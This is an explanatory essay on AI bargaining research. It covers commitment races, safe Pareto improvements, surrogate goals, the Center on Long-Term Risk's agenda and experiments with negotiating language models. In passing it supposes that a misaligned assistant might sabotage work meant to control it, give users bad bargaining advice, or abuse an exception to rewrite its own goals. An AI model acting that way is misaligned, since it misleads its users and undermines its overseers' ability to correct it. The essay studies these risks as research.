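The claim fails in a commitment race. In the earlier dispute over a stake of 100, a party benefits from giving up the option to lock in a demand only if its rival is more likely than not to lock one in. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that being good at collective action problems does not imply being good at commitment races. Its author still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects only that the usual arguments for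 this are overconfident.

Other defenders of waiting point to what much more capable systems could do. One forum commenter called extortion of an AI system an "exotic failure mode" compared with a takeover, and thought a self-modifying system might solve the problem before anyone extorted it. Another cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a new system whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty. The scenario describes what people who favor waiting expect to happen, but it is not evidence that they are right.

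The case for leaving bargaining problems to later AI systems depends on four assumptions: that the first AI systems people can trust will reason well about bargaining, that someone will ask them in time, that nothing irreversible will happen before they answer, and that their answers won't merely repeat views about rational choice they absorbed from their developers.

Much the same argument applies to alignment research, which many people also hope to automate. Alignment is harder to postpone, though, because people can't safely rely on an AI assistant's research until they have some reason to trust it, and they don't need a theory of bargaining to establish that trust.

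### What the first trusted systems will be good at

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) already uses AI models in its research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to bargaining that benefit every party. Its April 2026 agenda reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial context. CLR acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from specialists who may set a high standard. CLR also finds models helpful with some conceptual tasks and thinks the number of such tasks may soon grow quickly.

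Work on bargaining theory is hard to hand over to AI systems because mistakes in it are hard to see. In an example from CLR, two systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it finds that the other's is incompatible, but a rival that knows about the promise can exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional. An AI assistant could propose this promise as a solution in a well-written memo, and no quick test would expose the problem.

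CLR takes two obstacles to automating research from Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* People may be unable to tell whether an AI system's conceptual work is good. Models may also lack the data and tools for a specialized field until someone does the tedious work of supplying them.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) offers broader evidence from 951 critiques of position texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Human experts rated how central each critique's target was to the text, how strong, correct and clear the critique was, and how much of it was beside the point, and then gave it an overall score. More capable models agreed more closely with the experts, which supports leaving bargaining problems to later systems, since those should do better still. But letting a model reason at length before answering did not typically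 help. If that remains true, developers can't count on more thinking time to improve a model's judgment. The test also measures agreement with experts about existing criticisms, which is easier than finding a flaw that the experts missed.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a very capable task solver is unlikely to be cooperative if developers train it, as they now train agents, to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. After deployment, people and other systems react to the agent, so its environment stops resembling the one in which it learned. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems against counterparts that adapt.

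This is an argument rather than an experiment. It matters less to Kosoy's plan than it may seem, because an assistant can give good advice about negotiation without being a good negotiator. The argument is stronger if companies skip the advisory stage and send their most capable task solvers straight into negotiations.

CLR is building a benchmark to learn which parts of its research a model can do alone and where the model needs to check with a person. In one kind of task, the model must find places in a complex document that confuse different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". In another, it must distinguish important objections from superficially plausible ones, and in a third, it must reproduce or repair results that CLR has not published. For now, CLR plans to keep the benchmark private because it worries about the other uses of better conceptual reasoning. As a result,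 AI companies won't be able to use it to train models for the work CLR wants to delegate.

In one respect, research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is safer to delegate to AI than alignment research. A misaligned assistant might sabotage work intended to control it, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sees no clear incentive for it to sabotage a method that benefits all parties. This doesn't apply to all bargaining research, because the same assistant could still gain by giving its users bad advice about what to demand or when to commit.

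### Who asks, and when

A good adviser helps only people who consult it before they act. Shulman expected governments to have such advisers, and another commenter thought any sensibly designed assistant would warn its users when an order was going to end in disaster. Both were describing decisions that obviously concern war and peace. But developers also make training choices that affect how a system will bargain, and they may not ask for advice on these because they may not recognize that the choices concern bargaining.

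The *Responses* essay argues for working on commitment races now, partly because people might make bad decisions about commitments and build them into early AGIs. The aim is to know beforehand which decisions are probably bad, such as training systems to insist on a fair division with no other safeguards. The essay agrees that some questions can safely wait, but argues that it is complacent to assume early AGIs would understand commitment races better than people who have specialized in them.

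He also thought that knowing the risk of conflict between rational systems would help people judge how cautious to be in deploying even aligned ones. Good answers may not be enough, because two states that learn from their AI assistants how to make a trustworthy promise may still need years to build the means of verifying it. He was unsure how much this last point mattered.

Clifton and colleagues proposed a similar division of labor in the last essay of their 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They wanted research now on how to use aligned assistants to avoid conflict. But AI systems might become misaligned beyond correction before they could contribute much to that research. The only protection left might then be crude measures taken earlier, such as not rewarding systems for harming rivals.

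Critch preferred to build systems that fit into society from the start, rather than build ones that don't and hope they understand that their users want them to change. He considered this necessary for getting existential risk below about 3% or 1%. In his estimate, the largest category of existential risk came from causes other than individual systems being misaligned. Developers give up little by following his approach if making systems cooperative requires no more resources now than later. If it requires more now, each company has a reason to put it off until it has caught up with its rivals.

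Shulman's view that the urgent coordination problems are between people is a reason to work on governance now. Companies and governments decide how fast to develop AI, how much to check it, and whether to let it make binding commitments. Agreements about these decisions could give AI assistants time to work out the game theory, so someone who accepts this view may have very little reason to work on it.

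### Decisions that remove a later remedy

Leaving bargaining problems to later AI systems does little harm if people can undo whatever goes wrong in the meantime. The main worry in CLR's 2026 agenda is lock-out, where an early decision removes the option of using a cooperative method later. CLR distinguishes decisions that leave AI systems unable to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) from decisions that leave them able to use SPIs but with no reason to do so.

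In its example of inability, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval because they worry that a misaligned system might rewrite its own goals. Later, the AI faces a rival that threatens something its developers care about. One defense is to adopt a surrogate goal, such as keeping a certain worthless object intact, which would give the rival something harmless to threaten instead.

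Adopting a surrogate goal is a change of values, so an AI that must ask humans before changing its values has to ask first. In CLR's example it can't, because a war between AIs has wiped out humanity. The AI follows the rule anyway, so the threat still targets whatever the developers valued, and a rule meant to keep the AI safe has prevented a safer form of conflict. The developers could have avoided this by adding an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot reach any human.

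CLR thinks the clause would add minimal misalignment risk. But the AI would have to judge whether a change is really a surrogate goal and whether humanity is unreachable, and a misaligned system could abuse both judgments. A developer might reasonably prefer the strict rule, since the clause matters only if humanity is unreachable, the AI is still obedient, and a rival is still making threats.

The example also shows that little early work may be needed. Someone has to notice the problem before the developers settle on the rule, but one sentence would solve it, and an assistant asked to review the rule might well suggest that sentence. CLR hopes to collect many such scenarios and condense them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. It would drop the checklist if most of the danger turned out to come from broad commitment races, which no checklist can stop, or from mistakes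 that people would avoid if they knew about SPIs.

Lock-out through incentives is harder to repair, because the order of decisions can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's owner can demand 50 and be sure of getting it, or demand 60 with a 10% risk that the rival refuses and carries out a threat that leaves the owner 100 worse off. The table shows what each demand is worth, depending on who chooses it and when.

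| Who sets the demand | Worth of demanding 50 | Worth of demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|
| An owner whose own interests are under threat | 50 | 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 |
| An owner who expects to install a surrogate goal afterwards | 50 | 0.9 × 60 − 0 = 54 |
| A system that already has the surrogate goal | 50 | 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 |

An owner who plans to install the surrogate goal later will demand 60, because the threat, if carried out, will no longer hurt. The rival can foresee this and refuse to redirect its threats. A system that already has the surrogate goal minds losing the worthless object as much as the owner minded the original harm, so it demands 50, and the rival has no such reason to refuse. So surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If so, a company that settles its negotiating position before asking its assistants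 about surrogate goals may be too late to use them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hasn't established that it is right, and its agenda treats the ordering as an open question. The agenda also describes how delay could cause the lock-out. If a party has less reason to accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) once the other party has committed itself, moving second may lose the chance for one. Advice to keep all options open could therefore backfire, and CLR worries that its own interventions might delay commitments that would have supported SPIs.

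CLR agrees that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but denies that this is overwhelmingly likely, because hasty commitments might rule them out and ordinary progress in AI might not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain. This limits what the research can achieve. If AI systems would use SPIs in 90% of dangerous disputes without any help, research that prevented one in twenty of the remaining failures would change the outcome in 0.5% of disputes. If they would use SPIs in only half the disputes, the same success rate would change the outcome in 2.5%. CLR justifies the work by the size of the conflicts that SPIs could prevent, so its case for acting now again depends on how much worse than extinction those conflicts would be.

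### Views about rational choice that training passes on

Even if trustworthy AI assistants arrive in time and nobody has made an irreversible mistake, their advice could depend on their decision theory, meaning their account of how a rational agent should choose.

Two such accounts give different answers in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player faces a copy of itself. Causal decision theory recommends the choice whose effects are best. Your choice has no effect on your copy, and arming gives you one point more than disarming whatever the copy does, so the theory recommends arming. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what your copy will do. If you think the copy will match you with probability *r*, disarming is worth −*r* − 3(1 − *r*) and arming is worth −2*r*, so disarming is better whenever *r* is above three-quarters. Two copies that follow causal decision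 theory get −2 each, while two that follow evidential decision theory and think a match is that likely get −1 each.

Experience would not obviously correct an AI system's attitudes to decision theory. A system that underestimates a rival's army can lose a war and learn from it. But if two causal reasoners both arm and each receives a payoff of −2, each will conclude that disarming would have given it −3, because the other would still have armed. CLR's agenda accordingly describes attitudes to decision theory as not self-correcting. It also raises the question of how future systems' incentives to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) might depend on the attitudes of earlier systems and people, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

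Training can change such attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on these games made Kimi, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, more favorable to causal decision theory. Its answers also seemed slightly less favorable to the forum LessWrong, whose users tend to reject the causal answer in a related puzzle, but apparently only when a question about causal decision theory mentioned them. The essay calls for measurements in more realistic settings and tests of possible remedies, so it is too early to say how strongly ordinary training pushes models in either direction.

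A developer might train a system on multi-agent games for commercial reasons and later ask it how AI systems should treat one another's commitments. This is one way early AGIs could pick up the reasoning that Kokotajlo feared would draw them into commitment races. An aligned assistant would try to do what the developer wants, but that gives it no guidance on this question if the developer has no view about decision theory.

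People also disagree about decision theory, so researchers who start now would still pass on their own views to later systems. Early work can at least make the choice of views deliberate. *Responses* expresses doubt that AGIs would converge on one right answer, especially in time for high-stakes decisions. At a minimum, it suggests instructing aligned systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems that they might think they have to settle without consulting people. It concedes that this sounds obvious, and that the people consulted would need to understand the problems themselves.

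### How the speed of progress changes the ranking

Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years may conclude from that forecast either that bargaining research is urgent or that it is pointless. The next table uses invented numbers, and in it AI assistants become able to do good research on bargaining some time before AI systems can make dangerous commitments. In the right-hand column, AI progress and the assistants' research are both three times as fast, but leaders take just as long to understand the results and agree to use them.

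| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time until assistants can do the research | 72 months | 24 months |
| Time from then until dangerous commitments | 24 months | 8 months |
| Time the assistants need for the research | 6 months | 2 months |
| Time leaders need to adopt the results | 9 months | 9 months |
| Result of waiting for the assistants | 9 months to spare | 3 months too late |

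People can leave the problem to their AI assistants if progress is slower, but faster progress rules this out and also leaves less time for people to solve it themselves. A three-year research project started today, followed by nine months of adoption, would be finished after 45 months, but the dangerous commitments arrive after 32. With the same adoption period, a one-year project would be ready after 21 months. Fast progress therefore favors small projects that developers can use immediately, such as removing a bad rule, over a general theory of bargaining.

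Fast progress leaves less time for alignment, and without alignment nobody can trust AI systems' advice about bargaining. A researcher who expects alignment to be finished barely in time, or not at all, therefore has a reason to work on it first. That reason is weaker if so many people already work on alignment that one more would hardly speed it up, or if the alternative is a conflict project that would take a few months and that nobody else will do.

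Slower AI progress does not clearly favor either side. It gives researchers time to build a theory that AI assistants could later extend, which is a reason to start now. But it also means today's researchers know less about the systems they are theorizing about, and institutions have longer to improve without their help. In an older online debate, one commenter offered to bet that conflict would become less intense over the long run as societies get better at making and enforcing deals. He thought the real question was how much effort to spend on reducing it in the short run. His opponent answered that technology improves hiding as well as monitoring, and that intentions will probably remain easy to conceal for a long time.

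Whether bargaining problems can be left to later AI systems depends most on how much time passes between the first useful assistants and the first dangerous commitments. Nobody has measured this period, and the early arrival of powerful AI would not by itself make it short. An agreement between governments or companies that lengthened it by four months would make delegation work in the table's faster case, even without any bargaining research beforehand. This is the strongest form of Shulman's argument for putting coordination between people first. Researchers who expect no such agreement have more reason to look for the few decisions about bargaining that developers will make before they have an assistant useful enough to consult.

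## Safe Pareto improvements as a test of whether useful work can be done now

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the most developed result of conflict research so far, challenge the view that such research is premature. SPIs are changes to bargaining that leave every party better off, whatever each would have done otherwise. Baumann first proposed them informally. Researchers defined them formally in 2022 and proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each party would choose to use them. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published a list of problems with that proof. None of this work required an AI system capable of high-stakes bargaining. Whether the results will help once such systems exist depends on the details of the method.

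### The same demands with a cheaper war

In the earlier dispute over a stake of 100, A and B could each lock in a demand of 60, and the war that followed was worth 30 to each. Suppose both sides had added a clause to their commitments saying that if the demands clash, a simulated war awards the stake, as in Powell's territorial dispute. Each side would then avoid losing 20 in a real war and expect 50, without lowering its demand.

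| What the two sides were going to do | Result by default | Result with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both lock in 60 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| A locks in 60, B gives way | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| B locks in 60, A gives way | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| Both stay flexible | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Neither side does worse in any row, so A can accept the clause without knowing which row applies. A and B also don't have to agree on a fair division, which Kokotajlo's two AGIs failed to do.

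The table assumes that B still yields in the second row. With the clause in place, B could refuse A's demand and expect 50 from the simulation instead of the 40 it gets by yielding. The method therefore requires both sides to keep bargaining as if a clash meant a real war, and most of its difficulties come from this requirement.

Both sides must also trust the simulator. A lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning would work as well, but only if they agree on those chances. Japan could not have shown its plan of attack to a simulator that Russia could inspect, so the method works best when the parties know each other's strength and are fighting only because their commitments conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent and plans to discuss where the comparison fails.

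An SPI can make a conflict less destructive without preventing it. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause under which, if the demands clash, it will propose that both try to seize control without any doomsday device. The agents still fight, but they do less damage.

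### Instructions that depend on the other side's instructions

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gives the formal definition. Its example is two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do, because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. A commission can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so having an army is better whatever the other side does. If both commissions send an army to demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments don't know how likely this is and are unwilling to guess.

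The parliaments can still improve their prospects by changing the instructions. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home, to choose only between demanding and yielding, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions' choice has the same structure and payoffs as before, so the reasoning that would have led them to demand or yield should lead them to do the same now. Cases that would have ended in war now end with two leaders claiming the same desert without troops.

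Oesterheld and Conitzer define a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) as a new game in which every player is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, given the same representatives. They make two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The second assumption seems mild for a representative paid a commission based on the new payoffs. It is less obvious for a trained AI system, which might know that a clash between unarmed leaders is harmless and take more risks.

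Neither parliament could safely leave its army at home unilaterally, so each tells its commission to play the new game only if the other parliament has issued the same instruction. Otherwise, the commission sends the army to demand the desert.

Game theorists study such arrangements as program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that disarms only if the other program is identical to it. A player who switches to a program that always arms gains nothing, because the other program then arms too. Mutual disarmament is therefore an equilibrium of the program game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI is the outcome of some equilibrium in a program game, provided that default play gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee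 itself.

This shows that an SPI can be stable, but not that the players will arrive at it. They may also struggle to find one. If they can use only the actions already in the game, deciding whether it has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large games. The search is easy if players can replace a bad outcome with a lottery over better ones, as in the simulated war.

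Some SPIs require only one player to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two players deploy robots that share a resource. One robot has an incentive to steal it, so the other controls access tightly, which slows both down. If the first robot's player commits it not to steal, the other player no longer needs the controls. In the simplest version, the players' payoffs rise from 1 and 2 to 4 each.

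### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal that a potential victim of threats gives itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A demands 30 from B and threatens to create suffering that B considers as bad as losing 100. A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. B gives in 80% of the time, and A always carries out the threat when B refuses. A then expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22, and B expects to lose 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44.

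Before anyone threatens it, B adopts an extra goal, such as keeping a particular worthless statue intact. B now minds losing the statue about as much as it minds the suffering, and gives in equally often to threats of either. It chooses a statue that is slightly easier to destroy than the suffering is to create, so A would lose 9 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat.

Threatening the statue is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 9 = 22.2 to A, a little more than threatening suffering, so A threatens the statue. When B refuses, A destroys the statue and nobody suffers. By its original values, B now expects to lose only the 24 it gives up in concessions, instead of 44. A is slightly better off too, so it has no reason to object.

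The method works only if B gives in as often as before. If B gave in to threats against the statue only 70% of the time, A would expect 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 9 = 18.3 and would go back to threatening suffering. If B gave in 90% of the time, A would expect 26.1, and threatening B would have become more profitable. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition concession equivalence. It allows a small difference in A's favor, because a threatener who isn't sure that B's new goal is genuine needs some compensation for the risk.

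CLR notes that B can get the same result with only a policy of responding to threats against the statue as it would to threats of suffering, without changing its values broadly. Developers might prefer this narrow policy because it avoids giving a powerful system a strange new goal that could affect its behavior elsewhere.

### Cheaper conflict tempts each side to demand more

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if the parties' demands stay the same. But parties who know that a clash will do little harm may raise their demands, much as insured people may take more risks.

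In the simulated war example, suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will lock in a demand of 60. Without the clause, locking in is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 to B and staying flexible is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44, so B stays flexible. With the clause, a clash gives B 50 instead of 30, which raises the value of locking in to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54, so B locks in.

If A really has locked in, B's change of mind lowers A's payoff from 60 to 50, leaving A worse off than if nobody had thought of the clause. If A foresees this, it will refuse to sign. The clause is safe for any fixed pair of strategies, but its existence changes which strategies the parties choose.

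The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying two conditions that might prevent this, and hasn't settled which of them is necessary.

Participation independence requires a party to demand the same amount as it would have if the other side had not joined the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If B meets this condition, A loses nothing by signing the clause, because B will demand 60 or stay flexible whether or not A signs, and signing only makes a clash less harmful.

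Foreknowledge independence requires a party to demand the same amount it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other side would not join. In CLR's illustration, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would stay out. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

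The difference matters when a counterpart stays out. Suppose B still thinks that A is 60% likely to lock in, and that there is an even chance that A will sign. Locking in is then worth 48 to B, the average of 54 if A signs and 42 if it doesn't, while staying flexible is worth 44. So B locks in a demand of 60 that applies to everyone. If A then locks in without signing, they fight a real war and get 30 each. Had B known that A would not sign, it would have stayed flexible, and the two would have settled on 60 for A and 40 for B. B locked in only because it thought A might sign, which would have made any war safer.

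A developer could break foreknowledge independence without noticing, much like the owner in the earlier example, who demanded more because it expected to install a surrogate goal afterwards. Oesterheld, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) quotes, worries that someone who expects this protection in 20 years might decide many things differently before then, including how to train AI systems. CLR acknowledges that the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is unclear, although some researchers consider the requirement important. Its clearest advantage is that it limits the damage if the method fails. If other AI systems refuse to take part, a system that meets the requirement bargains with them exactly as it would have anyway.

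### Choosing among many improvements

The simulated war is one of many outcomes that both sides prefer to 30 each. A could propose that after a clash it should get 65 and B 35, and B could propose the reverse. If each accepts only its own proposal, they go to war, so they still have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the SPI selection problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its model, the players have probabilistic beliefs about each other, unlike Aliceland's parliament, and each submits the program that seems best given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so the players can miscoordinate even though their programs can read each other.

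In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The players get these payoffs if the assistants choose the same time slot. Otherwise there is no meeting and both players get 0.

| Agreed slot | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each player thinks the other's program will probably give way to an unconditional demand, so each submits a program that always insists on that player's favorite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

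To prevent this, each player can wrap its original program in a renegotiation program. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates, and works out what would happen if both original programs ran. If the result is wasteful, it looks for an outcome that both programs accept as an improvement, and plays its part in it. If it finds none, it keeps the original program's choice. Demands stay the same and only the consequences of a clash change, as with the simulated war.

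The selection problem arises because each player may accept only the improvement it prefers. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of outcomes instead. Player 1 can accept every outcome, including lotteries, that gives player 2 exactly 1 and gives itself 1 or more. Player 2 can do the reverse. Both sets contain the outcome in which each gets 1, so the programs settle on Slot 3.

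Each player has a reason to accept at least this much. Player 2 can get 1 by giving way completely, so player 1 can agree to an outcome in which player 2 gets 1 without rewarding stubbornness. If player 1 also accepted outcomes that give player 2 more than 1, player 2 would have a reason to reject everything else. Each player's set of acceptable outcomes also has to depend on the other's program. Otherwise, a player who added Slot 3 to its set might end up with Slot 3 when the other player would have agreed to something better.

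From this, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always does at least as well, by its own judgment, if it accepts such outcomes. If players break ties in favor of accepting more, each is certain to get at least a floor, which is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language summary by Macé and colleagues, describes this floor as each player's least preferred trade. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their method can't guarantee more than the floor, because in some cases the players get exactly that.

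The floor is worth more the worse the conflict would be. In the dispute over 100, one efficient outcome is that the other side takes everything, so the floor is 0. War is worth 30 to each side, so the theorem guarantees no improvement on it. But if each side lost 1,050 by fighting, war would be worth −1,000 to each, and a guarantee of 0 would remove almost all of the loss. The theorem therefore helps mainly when conflict would be catastrophic, which suits researchers who work on conflict because of its worst outcomes.

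### What the proof takes for granted

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players can read each other's programs exactly, can recognize a renegotiation program when they see one, know each other's payoffs, and commit at the same time. They call this framework idealized and leave relaxing the assumptions to later work. They think the method should extend to players with private information, but for now the proof covers miscoordination and not Fearon's case of a rival that hides its strength.

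The assumption about beliefs is harder to assess. Each player must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If their programs don't renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's original program. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would do otherwise, since punishing a willingness to renegotiate has no benefit in itself.

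The Center on Long-Term Risk has since described a way in which being willing to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) might leave an agent worse off. Agents may avoid using detailed information about each other because they fear that a rival could exploit how they respond to it. They might instead use a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. An agent that doesn't use SPIs could then demand more from every agent that does, assuming that such agents dislike conflict. In that case, the proof would no longer apply.

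Lukas Finnveden, who had commented on the 2024 paper, pointed out a second flaw. The paper's algorithm offers the floor to any counterpart whose program renegotiates in the required format, however aggressively it does so. Suppose a failed renegotiation means a war worth −1,000 to B, so B would have agreed to an even split worth 50. Once A offers a floor of 0 unconditionally, B can hold out for 80 and risk only getting 0 instead of 50. CLR thinks A could solve this by making the offer conditional on B not bargaining harder because of it. This fix looks straightforward to CLR, but CLR hasn't yet confirmed that the proof still works.

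The repair would make the method depend even more on A knowing what B would have demanded without the offer, which is difficult to establish. Without that knowledge, A can't tell whether B is bargaining harder because of the offer. In a program game, A can read B's code and run it against a different opponent. But if B is a neural network with billions of parameters, advised by people whose reasons nobody wrote down, inspecting B may not show what it would have done. If A can't verify this, it has good reason to fear exploitation.

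Some methods require less verification. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether a developer could give its AI a surrogate goal and then delegate all bargaining to it, so that counterparts would have to check only the change of goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching what happens in the game. One type is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. For example, Bobbesia can see an army in the desert without knowing what the Aliceland commission is thinking. But when others can check a promise only afterwards, a party is deterred from breaking it only if the breach would have bad consequences for that party.

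The assumption that both sides commit at the same time may matter less, although an agent that can broadcast its commitment first has different incentives from one that can't. CLR reports that in unpublished work the core argument did not seem to depend on the assumption, but says it still has to check this more precisely.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification. An SPI is better for everyone than some default, but that doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy the players could have used, so it is unclear why they should choose it. If Aliceland's parliament expects Bobbesia to back down, for example, it might do better by ordering its commission to invade. The approach of DiGiovanni and colleagues is one way to close the gap, because a player can wrap any program, even a very aggressive one, in a renegotiation program.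 It closes the gap only as far as their assumptions about beliefs hold.

These objections weaken the theorem, but they are also evidence that the research is not premature. Researchers found a specific flaw in a published algorithm, proposed a repair, and could identify which assumption each objection challenges. Criticism is not usually this precise when it is too early to make progress. The remaining questions are less encouraging because most concern how real AI systems will read, trust and respond to one another, which a better proof can't tell us.

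### From theorems to trained models

A researcher who had published a formal critique of surrogate goals responded to the 2026 agenda online. He wrote that he had thought about SPIs a lot but always ended up working on other things because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress. He asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help if most of the agenda succeeded. Another reader asked what tests on current models could reveal about much more powerful ones. The reply was that safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and that conflict research is no different.

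The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models for several kinds of mistake. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), perhaps at the user's request. It might overlook an SPI in a situation that clearly calls for one, or give wrong answers about the concept after reading a definition. It might refuse to use an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives, or treat a question that experts dispute as settled. It might also make a high-stakes commitment without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools.

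CLR wants to test only for unambiguous failures, because researchers still disagree about much of the theory and a test that counted a reasonable opinion as a failure would be useless. It plans to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later use simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. It also wants to see whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improve its answers. If they do, AI companies could adopt them easily.

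CLR itself doubts how much it will learn from these tests, because clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and evidence from current models may not transfer to later ones. It looks for narrow mistakes rather than trying to change how models bargain in general, partly because it worries about delaying useful commitments. If the tests are uninformative, it will put more effort into theory and into preparing to delegate research to AI systems.

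The work was still at an early stage by the summer of 2026. In February the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make SPIs more likely, and people from outside CLR urged it to clarify its concepts and look for unambiguously bad behavior in models. CLR's summer update mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a workflow for such tests, the next steps after his first attempts, and his rough standard for an unambiguous mistake. He keeps the code in a private repository and invites collaborators. A failure rate would help with the dispute over priorities because it would be evidence about CLR's claim that ordinary progress may not produce careful reasoning about bargaining.

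Theoretical work continues alongside the tests. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page argues that researchers have wrongly assumed that bargaining agents play an equilibrium, and that this has held back work on SPIs. It recommends asking what the agents could believe and what each choice would lead to given those beliefs. Another post examines why an agent might expect to do better by opting out, and when researchers can remove each reason. CLR has also published plans for its SPI work in 2027, but it intends to keep asking experts for feedback on them and says it wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

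## What tests and incidents show about how current AI systems treat each other

Language models already negotiate contracts for companies, so researchers can observe how AI systems deal with one another. These observations help set research priorities only if researchers can tell why a model failed. Two agents might miss a good deal because neither can rely on the other's promises, because one reasons too poorly to see the deal, or because one aims to make the other lose. Cooperative AI research addresses the lack of trust, and general progress in AI should fix poor reasoning. Alignment research tries to prevent harmful aims, which are a fault in a single model. A failure therefore supports prioritizing conflict research most clearly if it persists in the most capable models and their aims are not at fault.

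Hammond and colleagues sort failures between AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also name seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including hidden information, weak commitments and selection pressure during training. They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, which is a useful test for real incidents. In 2025 they complained that developers still tested their systems in isolation, even though those systems would soon interact.

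### Negotiating a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models play a buyer and a seller who took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew what demand to expect and the seller did not, much like a conflict in which one side hides its strength. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with what perfectly rational players would do.

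The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, ignoring delay. But they took about three rounds on average, while rational players would have needed 1.25. If each extra round shrank the gain by 10%, a deal in the third round would be worth 81% of its first-round value. At the rates Liang and Xu used, delay reduced the agents' joint gain by between 21% and 34% of the possible total. They call this a stress test rather than an estimate of actual losses from waiting, and software can exchange three offers very quickly.

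Most of the other failures came from a lack of skill. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group never. The strongest models also captured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. This supports the view that later systems will handle bargaining without much help, at least when a failed negotiation means only a lost sale.

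Of the variation in who gained that Liang and Xu's experimental design produced, 90% came from how patient the prompts told each agent to be. An owner may therefore get a larger share by telling an agent to act as if delay hurts the owner less than it does. If both owners do this, both may lose, since bargaining took longer when Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from the prompts. More capable models may not solve this problem, because an agent that follows its instructions faithfully would still hold out.

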